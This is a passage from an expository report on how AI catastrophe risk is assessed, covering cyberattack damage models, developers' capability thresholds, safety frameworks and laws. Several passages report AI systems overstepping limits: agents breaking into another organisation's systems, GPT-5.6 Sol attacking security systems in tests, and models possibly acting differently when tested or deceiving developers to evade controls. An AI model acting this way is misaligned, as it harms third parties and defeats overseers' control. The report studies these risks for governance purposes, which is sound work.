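The three totals from the four-step example fall in the first three rows. If the catastrophe would kill 500 million people, they give risk levels of 9, 8 and 7, so the rating changes little across that enormous range of probabilities. This is convenient for a decision-maker, but it comes from giving severity so much weight. For example, a 1-in-50-million chance of 600 million deaths rates 6, while a 0.09% chance of 3 million deaths rates only 5, even though the expected deaths are 12 in the first case and 2,700 in the second.

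For every path, the assessors record their assumptions and reasons, the quality of their evidence, possible biases and how much the result would change if a key assumption were wrong. This record may be the most useful part of the workbook, because a later reader can reject one assumption and rework the estimate without starting again.

Team members estimate separately, compare their reasons where their estimates differ widely, and then keep the highest well-justified estimate. Wisakanto and colleagues chose this rule to avoid underestimating risks, but it also pushes estimates up as teams get larger. If each assessor independently has a 20% chance of making a plausible overestimate, the chance that at least one member of a five-person team does so is 67%.

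The final report card shows the highest risk level for each group of aspects and for the whole system. It comes with the full log and a second table that counts the scenarios in each cell. Like other matrices, the report card doesn't show how risks add up. It would give fifty independent scenarios with a 0.5% chance each the same rating as one such scenario, although the chance that at least one of the fifty happens is 22%.

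### Nine models of AI-assisted cyberattack

Cybercrime is a better place to try the method because attacks are common and leave some records. SaferAI, a French non-profit, built models of nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, calculated the expected damage from each as:

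yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

They used a standard catalogue of hackers' tactics to split the chance of success into steps, such as getting into a network and moving through it. For each model, they first estimated the damage attackers would do without useful help from AI, relying mainly on past incidents and security companies' reports. An outside expert reviewed the figures.

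Turning an AI system's test scores into probabilities was harder. The researchers used two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws. They ranked the tasks by difficulty and chose five from each benchmark. They then asked experts to estimate each part of the risk model on the assumption that attackers had an AI system that could solve a given task and all the easier ones. When a new AI system comes out, someone can enter its scores into the model without asking the experts again.

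The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The nine covered only one model, ransomware attacks on small companies, because even that required about 50 estimates from each person in each of two rounds. For each estimate, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values. They discussed their disagreements between rounds.

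For the other eight models, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5, an AI model from Anthropic, to play five invented experts. One human expert checked its answers for implausible values. A simulation then combined the estimates. Each run took all its values from the same invented expert, so that a pessimist's answers stayed together.

AI as capable as the best systems of October 2025 raised the expected damage in seven of the nine models. The largest proportional rise was for amateur phishing. No single part of the formula explained the increases across all the models, but the number of attempts per attacker was never the main cause.

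The two decreases, for state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, deserve little weight. The simulated experts argued that AI tools would get in skilled attackers' way, but they tended to give narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the original data had, which can lower an average by itself. For example, if a loss is equally likely to be $1 million, $2 million or $12 million, the average is $5 million. Replacing the $12 million with $3 million cuts the average to $2 million, though the middle value is unchanged.

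The ransomware model allowed a direct comparison between human experts and experts simulated by AI. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These differences multiply, so if all three quantities in the formula were 70% lower, the expected damage would be 37 times smaller. In the results, the human experts' estimate of the increase in risk was sometimes more than ten times the simulated experts'.

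The human experts also disagreed with one another, especially about quantities and about more capable AI. One gave a figure that was a third of the no-AI baseline, perhaps because they had overlooked it. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. This is sensible because eight of the nine models depend on estimates from one AI model.

### Two uses for a model

The September 2026 paper by Jackson and colleagues reports on a workshop with 22 experts and compares SaferAI's approach with one from the University of California, Berkeley. The Berkeley proposal, *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), uses a Bayesian network to estimate whether AI has pushed cyber risk beyond what society should tolerate, and illustrates the method with phishing.

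| | SaferAI | Berkeley |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A particular attacker, target and method | The conditions that together determine the risk |
| Result | Expected yearly damage, with a range | Probability of crossing a stated limit |
| Main use | Finding the steps where defences would help most | Deciding when to require an audit or pause a release |
| Main difficulty | A few scenarios can't cover every attack | A large network needs many estimates and has little data |

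SaferAI also draws its models as Bayesian networks, so the difference between the approaches is the question each is meant to answer. A company deciding which defence to buy can use a model whose total is too low, provided it ranks the defences correctly. A regulator deciding whether a system is safe enough to release can't rely on such a model, because an underestimate could let a dangerous system through.

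Developers of the SaferAI and Berkeley approaches and of the workbook helped write the workshop paper, so it isn't an outside review. It discusses weaknesses in both approaches but none in the workbook's method, which it calls "robust and defensible".

### Checking one step at a time

Nobody can check a model of an AI catastrophe against past cases, and waiting for a catastrophe to test it would defeat the model's purpose. Even for ordinary cybercrime, sources report very different losses for the same kind of attack. As more attackers use AI, it will also become harder to tell how well they would have done without it.

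Researchers can test individual steps, however. An uplift study compares how many novices complete a task in two groups, one with access to an AI model and one without. Suppose such a study narrows one of the four steps above from 5% to 50% down to 20% to 30%. The overall probability would then range from about 0.0025% to 3.75%. The upper end is still 1,500 times the lower end, so most of the uncertainty would remain.

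An experiment that shows one step is very unlikely is much more useful, because a chain can't be more probable than its least probable step. If one step has at most a 0.1% chance and the other three each have a 50% chance, the whole chain has at most a 0.0125% chance. Developers can therefore learn a lot from a chain without trusting its total probability, if they can find a step that is necessary and testable.

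Building a model can also show where evidence is missing. SaferAI had no suitable benchmark for social engineering, in which attackers trick people into giving them access, so its experts judged that step from AI systems' results on hacking tasks. A social engineering benchmark would probably improve the phishing model more than another round of expert opinions.

Workshop participants also suggested building several models with different assumptions. Two models may disagree widely about yearly damage but agree on which of three defences would reduce it most. That agreement is reassuring only if the models don't share a mistake. Shared mistakes are a particular concern with AI-simulated experts, because the same kind of system then both poses the risk and estimates it.

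### Missing routes and attackers who adapt

A chain gives the probability of one route to a catastrophe. Ten other routes that nobody has modelled, each with a 0.06% chance, would add about 0.6%, ten times the middle estimate for the four-step example. Some workshop participants therefore treated current results as lower bounds. But if the probabilities of the modelled steps are overestimated, the total could be too high even with routes missing. Analysts can add an allowance for unknown routes, like the one for a faulty model in the particle collider case, but they would have to guess its size.

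Dependence between steps is easier to handle, at least in principle. An AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it, and SaferAI allows for some of this dependence by tying its estimates to benchmark scores. But the number of possible links grows quickly, from 10 pairs among five quantities to 45 among ten, and experts would struggle to estimate 45 correlations that nobody has measured. A small model with a few well-understood links may be more reliable than a detailed one.

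Adaptive attackers are a more serious problem because, unlike pumps, they look for another method when one is blocked. Suppose attackers succeed 30% of the time by one method and 20% by another, and they use the better one. If a company blocks the first method completely, the attackers will switch to the second and succeed 20% of the time. A model that includes only the first method would wrongly show the risk falling to zero.

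Criminals change their methods. Murray and colleagues describe a ransomware group, Cl0p, that used to both steal and encrypt victims' files but increasingly only steals them. A model in which encryption is an essential step would count those attacks as failures. Analysts can include several methods and update the model when attackers change tactics, or simulate attackers and defenders who respond to each other. Workshop participants doubted that the field had enough money and staff to keep up.

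If the danger is an AI system escaping human control, the system may be the adversary. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that an AI system might find ways to fail that its designers never considered. It might also behave differently when it can tell it is being tested, so even a carefully measured probability for one step could be far too low.

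## What can be scored when no probability can be given?

An assessor who doesn't trust a probability built from uncertain steps can score something easier to observe instead. AI developers rate what a model can do, and lawmakers define how much harm counts as catastrophic. Risk researchers suggest keeping the probability but also rating the knowledge behind it.

### Rating the knowledge behind a judgment

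Terje Aven, a Norwegian risk researcher, argues that a probability means little without the knowledge behind it, and that a matrix cell doesn't show this knowledge. In 2009, Aven and Roger Flage proposed rating the knowledge as strong, medium or weak. It is strong only if the assumptions are very reasonable, reliable data are plentiful, experts broadly agree, and people understand the phenomenon well enough to predict it accurately. It is weak if it clearly fails any of these conditions, and medium otherwise.

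Take the risk that, within a year, criminals use an AI model to carry out a cyberattack that costs more than $1 billion. An assessor might rate the knowledge like this:

| Aspect | What the assessor has | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | Developers' safeguards will keep the ability away from criminals all year | Weak |
| Data | Many test results and records of smaller attacks, but few attacks of this size | Medium |
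| Agreement | Experts differ widely on how many attackers there are and how much AI helps them | Weak |
| Understanding | Engineers know how such attacks work but can't predict what attackers will choose to do | Medium |

The assumption about safeguards is weak because criminals may not need a safeguarded model. In the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, the computer scientist Stephen Casper estimates that open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, stay about six months behind the best closed ones. Criminals could therefore get an ability that a company restricts in its closed model after a similar delay.

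The overall rating is weak. The rating for the caravan park's flood would be medium or strong, because there are river records and the hydrology is well understood, even though the two probabilities might be the same.

Aven later suggested how to use the rating in a decision. If the probability is only slightly below an organisation's limit, the organisation should accept the risk only when the knowledge is strong. If the probability is far below the limit, medium knowledge is enough. When the knowledge is weak, the organisation should give the probability little weight, however low it is. Under this rule, if a company's limit for the $1 billion attack is 5% and its assessor guesses 2%, the guess doesn't justify accepting the risk.

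This helps keep readers from seeing too much certainty in a dot on a grid. It also shows where to look for better evidence, starting with the weakest row. But it hardly distinguishes between AI catastrophes. Experts disagree and data are missing for nearly all of them, so a list of twenty would probably get twenty weak ratings, which wouldn't help a government with money to prevent three of them decide which three. A weak rating also doesn't show whether the guess is too high or too low.

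In Aven's more detailed method, the assessor judges separately for each assumption how far it could be wrong, what difference that would make and how likely the error is. This would separate the twenty risks better, but it brings back the probabilities the assessor was trying to avoid.

### Scoring what a model can do

A capability threshold is a level of AI ability at which a developer commits to stronger safeguards. For example, the developer tests whether its model could help someone build a bioweapon and strengthens its safeguards if it could. It doesn't have to forecast whether anyone will build one.

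OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical, for each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A model with a High capability significantly increases an existing danger and needs adequate safeguards before release. A model with a Critical capability creates a new kind of danger and needs safeguards during development too.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective in July, has four thresholds. The first covers known chemical and biological weapons, and the second covers new ones. The third covers AI systems with enough access and independence that they could plausibly sabotage the work of the people relying on them. The fourth covers AI that automates research. A model meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the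 cost, or if AI seems to have doubled the pace of AI progress. Doubling means making two years' progress in one, so a yearly gain of ninefold would become 81-fold.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that the company had only one level for most dangers, and that it linked these levels to a "heightened risk" of "severe harm" without defining either phrase.

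| Developer | Severity named | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | In words only |
| Anthropic | "Catastrophic" harm; for new weapons, comparable to COVID-19 or worse | In words only |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | "Severe harm", undefined | In words only |

These documents use words for probability throughout. OpenAI commits to evaluating the likelihood of severe harm once its safeguards are in place. Anthropic wants developers to make a strong argument that their models won't make users "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe. But "significantly" could mean very different amounts of added risk, depending on how likely a catastrophe already is. Doubling a yearly chance of 1 in 100 adds a hundred times as much risk as doubling a chance of 1 in 10,000.

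The best argument for capability thresholds is that people can agree on them without agreeing on a probability. Two people whose estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe differ more than a hundredfold can both accept that a company should lock down a model that can design a new pathogen. They can also check whether a model has reached that threshold, but they could never check an estimate of the yearly chance of extinction.

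One objection to capability tests is that they address only the first factor in the workbook's formula for misuse, the chance that the ability exists. A model that certainly has the ability gets the same rating whether the chance of disaster is 0.1% (a 10% chance of misuse and a 1% chance of success) or 10% (a 50% chance of misuse and a 20% chance of success).

Developers can also put the thresholds in the wrong place. In the forum post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, one critic of OpenAI's first version worried that a system could plausibly kill everyone without reaching Critical in any category. That version also had Low and Medium levels, which OpenAI later dropped. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, another online commentary, calls this a loss because the lower levels let readers compare models that were not yet dangerous.

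### The Critical rating of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI first used its top level in 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it was still developing. By 1 September it had firmer evidence, which it set out in *Path to Astra* (2026).

A model is Critical for cybersecurity if, without human guidance, it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

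Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built another version of the test from 20 serious flaws that became known more recently. Astra did much better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system.

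That is good evidence for the rating, but it was less clear what the rating should lead to. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI had to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard, which it had not yet written. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened its protections. It then concluded that these protections "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" and released the model on 3 September, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

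The test results don't show how small the remaining risk is. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who made 20 attempts would have an 83% chance (1 − 0.915²⁰) of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI also monitors accounts and blocks suspicious activity, so the true figure could be far lower. Whoever decided that the safeguards were sufficient had to judge how much lower, but OpenAI published no figure for that judgment.

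OpenAI also had to consider attacks that nobody asked for. In July, its AI agents broke into another organisation's systems during a cybersecurity test, in what became known as the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI then tested whether models would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing a difficult task. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. This is a large improvement, but there could still be a small chance that Astra would attempt an attack. If a model attempts an attack in 1 of 1,000 cases, there is about a 90% chance that 100 tests will include no attempts.

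In August, OpenAI began rewriting the framework because models were approaching or reaching its highest thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). A scale that puts Astra and any stronger successor in the same top level can't distinguish between them, just as a severity scale that ends at "more than 1,000 deaths" can't distinguish between disasters above that number.

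### Twelve frameworks without a numerical tolerance

Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of 12 AI developers against 65 criteria. Most of the team were at SaferAI, the non-profit that built the nine cyberattack models. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best feature of each framework would have scored 54%.

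One criterion asks for a risk tolerance that combines severity and probability. A company would meet it with a statement such as "we accept at most a 1-in-10,000 chance per year that our models contribute to 1,000 or more deaths". None of the 12 had anything like this:

| Criterion | Highest score |
|---|---|
| Tolerance described in words | 75% (Meta) |
| Tolerance that combines severity and probability | 10% (Meta, OpenAI and Magic) |
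| Outside guidance on setting the tolerance | 10% (Google DeepMind) |
| Numerical standard for safeguards against misuse | 10% or less |
| Reasons why the safeguards keep risk within the tolerance | 50% (Google DeepMind) |

On this scale, 10% means a company barely acknowledges the issue. OpenAI got 10% because it defined severe harm in numbers but didn't say what probability of that harm it would accept. Meta also got 10%, for hoping that people would learn to quantify risks and benefits. Cohere, which came last overall, rates the likelihood and severity of various harms from Low to Very High, much like a traditional matrix. NVIDIA multiplies likelihood by severity and by how easily people could observe the problem, but doesn't connect the result to particular accident scenarios.

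The low scores partly reflect the criteria, which Stelling and colleagues took from a risk management proposal based on industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They accept that this standard is aspirational for a young field. They scored companies' written frameworks rather than their practices, and Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, while OpenAI is rewriting its own. None of this affects the main finding, because the absence of a number is easy to check and doesn't depend on the scorer's judgment.

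A company can decide how much risk of a disaster to accept without knowing whether it meets that tolerance, just as a driver can know the speed limit when the speedometer is broken. It could object that a figure such as 1 in 10,000 is falsely precise because nobody can defend it, and that may well be true if the figure is an estimate of the disaster's probability, but a tolerance is not an estimate. However, a tolerance that nobody can check would achieve little by itself.

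### Arguments and checklists

AI developers increasingly offer a written argument where a reactor operator would give a number. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes them as one of the company's new processes, along with a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and from there to release. Anthropic's "strong argument" has much the same role.

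A safety case is an argument, so it can combine evidence that no scale can, such as a test result, a security audit and the design of a monitoring system, and a critic can attack any single step. But Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) contend in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that AI researchers have borrowed the format and left out much of what makes it effective. Aerospace engineers start building the safety case when they start designing the aircraft. They identify hazards, set an acceptable level of risk and change the design to meet it. Most AI safety cases are written only at the end and argue that testers found nothing seriously wrong. Not crashing in tests isn't enough to make an aircraft safe to fly, and a safety case written afterwards can become a formality.

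The word "acceptably" also needs a definition. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticises OpenAI's 2025 framework because its sections on safeguards generally don't specify how sure the company must be that the safeguards work. Without that standard, two reviewers could agree on every fact in a safety case and still disagree about whether it succeeds.

*Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective* (Murphy and Matthews, 2026) proposes a checklist of 64 observable factors for everyday business uses of AI. A manager assessing a hiring system would report whether anyone has tested it for bias, whether the use is new and how often similar incidents have happened, rather than estimate how likely it is to discriminate. Two managers are more likely to agree on those answers than on a probability. However, the scheme adds the factors up, so whoever sets their weights is still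 deciding how likely an incident is. The checklist also depends partly on past incidents, which makes it a poor fit for events that have never happened.

### Severity lines in law

California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a kind the law lists, such as help with a biological weapon, an unsupervised cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control. New York's legislature first passed its RAISE Act with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, and later amendments brought it close to California's.

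These lines are far below the ones that some developers chose for themselves:

| Source | People | Money | Money per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | $20 million |
| xAI (2025) | More than 100 dead | More than $1 billion | $10 million |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions | Roughly $100 million |
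| Delphi study's top band | More than 1 million dead | More than $100 billion | $100,000 |

A cyberattack that did $5 billion of property damage could count as a catastrophe under California law but fall well short of OpenAI's "severe harm". OpenAI therefore published a second document for legal purposes in May, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026). It uses the $1 billion threshold but mentions only "fatalities", whereas California also counts serious injuries. Anthropic declines to use any statutory definition in its main policy and covers the legal definitions elsewhere.

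A severity line is useful because people can usually tell afterwards whether an event crossed it. It also lets researchers ask the same question. The Harvard Gazette reports that Casper and colleagues adopted the line of 50 people or $1 billion for their study of AI-assisted terrorism because frontier AI laws use it. If forecasters used this line too, their answers would be easier to compare than those from the Delphi study and LEAP.

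The definition still depends on likelihood, however, through the words "foreseeable and material". The law gives no figure for "material", so a developer has to decide whether a 1-in-1,000 chance of 60 deaths qualifies. The words "single incident" also allow accident splitting, because twenty separate attacks that killed 40 people each would not meet the threshold.

### Tiers in the EU Code of Practice

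The European Union's AI Act puts legal duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic" risks. Companies can show that they comply by following a Code of Practice, which requires them to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk. The estimates can be in words or numbers, and the Code gives a risk matrix as one acceptable format.

To decide whether a risk is acceptable, companies must define measurable tiers based on capabilities, though they may add estimates of risk. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached. OpenAI has three tiers each for cyberattacks, for loss of control, and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It says it estimates the severity and probability of harm in all three areas, but it does not give the estimates.

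OpenAI's highest cyber tier uses the same two conditions as its Critical threshold. Astra met at least one of them in September, so the scale published in May had no cyber tier above the model's. OpenAI can solve this by adding a fourth tier, but someone will then have to decide how much more capable a model must be before its risk becomes unacceptable, with no accident record to guide the choice.

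### Deadlines for reporting AI incidents

Lawmakers have also set time bands for AI companies, like those in hospitals and cybersecurity:

| Rules | Incident | Deadline for first report | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Imminent danger of death or serious injury | 24 hours | In force |
| California | Other critical safety incidents | 15 days | In force |
| New York | Safety incidents | 72 hours | Due to start on 1 January 2027 |
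| EU Code | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Applies to companies that signed |
| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | Applies to companies that signed |
| EU Code | A death | 10 days | Applies to companies that signed |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days | Applies to companies that signed |

The Code is voluntary, but the AI Act itself has required companies to report serious incidents without undue delay since August 2025.

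The European bands sensibly follow urgency more than severity, so they are not a ranking of harm. A company has two days to report a power failure and ten to report a death, presumably because a quick warning can still limit the damage from a failing grid.

California's definition of a critical safety incident also includes some near misses. If a model deceives a company to get around the company's controls, outside a test, and this shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe, the company must report it even if nobody is hurt. Such reports could eventually give forecasters the count of small failures that they lack, although companies must again judge a probability to decide whether the risk has "materially increased".

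### If extinction is infinitely bad

A more radical objection is that no matrix can include human extinction, because extinction would be infinitely bad. Infinity multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinity, so a 1-in-a-trillion chance of extinction would have the same expected loss as a 50% chance, and both would outweigh any disaster with survivors.

One reply is that the loss is enormous but finite. If 10 billion people at a time could live on Earth for another billion years, with lives of 80 years, there would be about 1.25 × 10¹⁷ future lives. A 1-in-a-trillion chance of losing them is an expected loss of 125,000 lives, and a 50% chance is an expected loss of about 6 × 10¹⁶, so the two risks can be compared again, and the second is far larger. This reply fails for anyone who thinks that humanity could last forever, or that its survival has a value no number of lives can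 match.

But even an infinite loss doesn't make all extinction risks equal. A 5% chance of extinction is clearly better than a 10% chance. The philosopher Alan Hájek made a related point about Pascal's wager, the argument that any chance of an infinite reward in heaven makes it rational to believe in God. If only expected value counts, tossing a coin to decide whether to believe is as good as simply believing, because half of infinity is still infinity. That is absurd, so the fault lies in multiplying probabilities by infinity. A matrix's designer could instead give extinction its own column and rank the risks in it by probability alone, which would make the likelihood axis more important.

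The drawback is that preventing extinction would always come first. A programme that lowered the probability of extinction by one in a trillion would outrank one that was certain to save a billion lives, and few people would accept that. A government could avoid this result by ignoring extinction risks below some minimum probability, but it would then need to know which risks those were.

A milder form of the objection doesn't involve infinity. Suppose each severity band is ten times worse than the one before, but events in it are only five times rarer. Each band then contributes twice as many expected deaths as the last. With ten bands from one death to the death of everyone, the top band accounts for about half of the total, and if the bands continued forever, the total would grow without limit. In 2009, the economist Martin Weitzman derived a similar result for climate change, in which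 the expected loss has no limit if extreme outcomes don't become rare quickly enough. William Nordhaus, another economist, replied that this depends on special assumptions about how the probabilities fall and how bad the worst outcomes can be. In a matrix, the cell that assessors know least about may matter more than all the others combined.

### Where the probability goes

A decision to release a model depends on an assumption about the probability of disaster, even if no one states it. Suppose a company could reduce the chance of a $200 billion disaster by delaying a release for a month, at a cost of $1 billion. If the company would have to pay for the whole disaster, releasing the model now makes financial sense only if the delay would lower the probability by less than 0.5 percentage points. If it expected to pay only $20 billion of the damage, that threshold would rise to 5 points. Whoever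 approves the release acts as if the reduction were below some such threshold.

Stelling and colleagues likewise argue that a company without a stated risk tolerance sets one implicitly when it chooses its safeguards, and that this tolerance is then hard for outsiders to examine. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the established practice is for an organisation to set its criteria for acceptable risk at the planning stage, before it begins any analysis.

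Testing whether a model has reached a threshold can also become a matter of judgment. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached one of its thresholds for automated research, but admitted that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". OpenAI sometimes treats a model as having reached a threshold when the company can't show that it hasn't. This cautious rule needs no probability, but someone still has to decide how much doubt is enough to apply it.

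Comparisons between companies can hide a probability too. Suppose five companies offer equally capable models, attackers need only one of them, and the chance of a disaster is 10%. Withdrawing any one model would leave that chance unchanged, so each company could truthfully report that it adds almost no risk. Anthropic calls this reasoning marginal risk analysis. Its board and an oversight trust must approve any decision that relies heavily on it, and the company also undertakes to report the absolute risk. Reporting the absolute risk is the right safeguard because people face the full 10% however the companies divide it.

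The hidden judgment matters most when a company changes its rules. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. Since February 2026, it has recommended its strictest standards to the whole industry but hasn't promised to follow them alone. It still promises to delay its most capable models if it clearly leads its competitors and can't make a strong argument that the risk is contained. Anthropic's reason for the change is that if one careful company paused, the least careful ones could take the lead. This may be true, but it is a claim about probabilities, namely that a catastrophe is less likely if Anthropic continues than if it stops. Without figures for either case, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic now thinks the danger is smaller or is willing to accept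 more of it.
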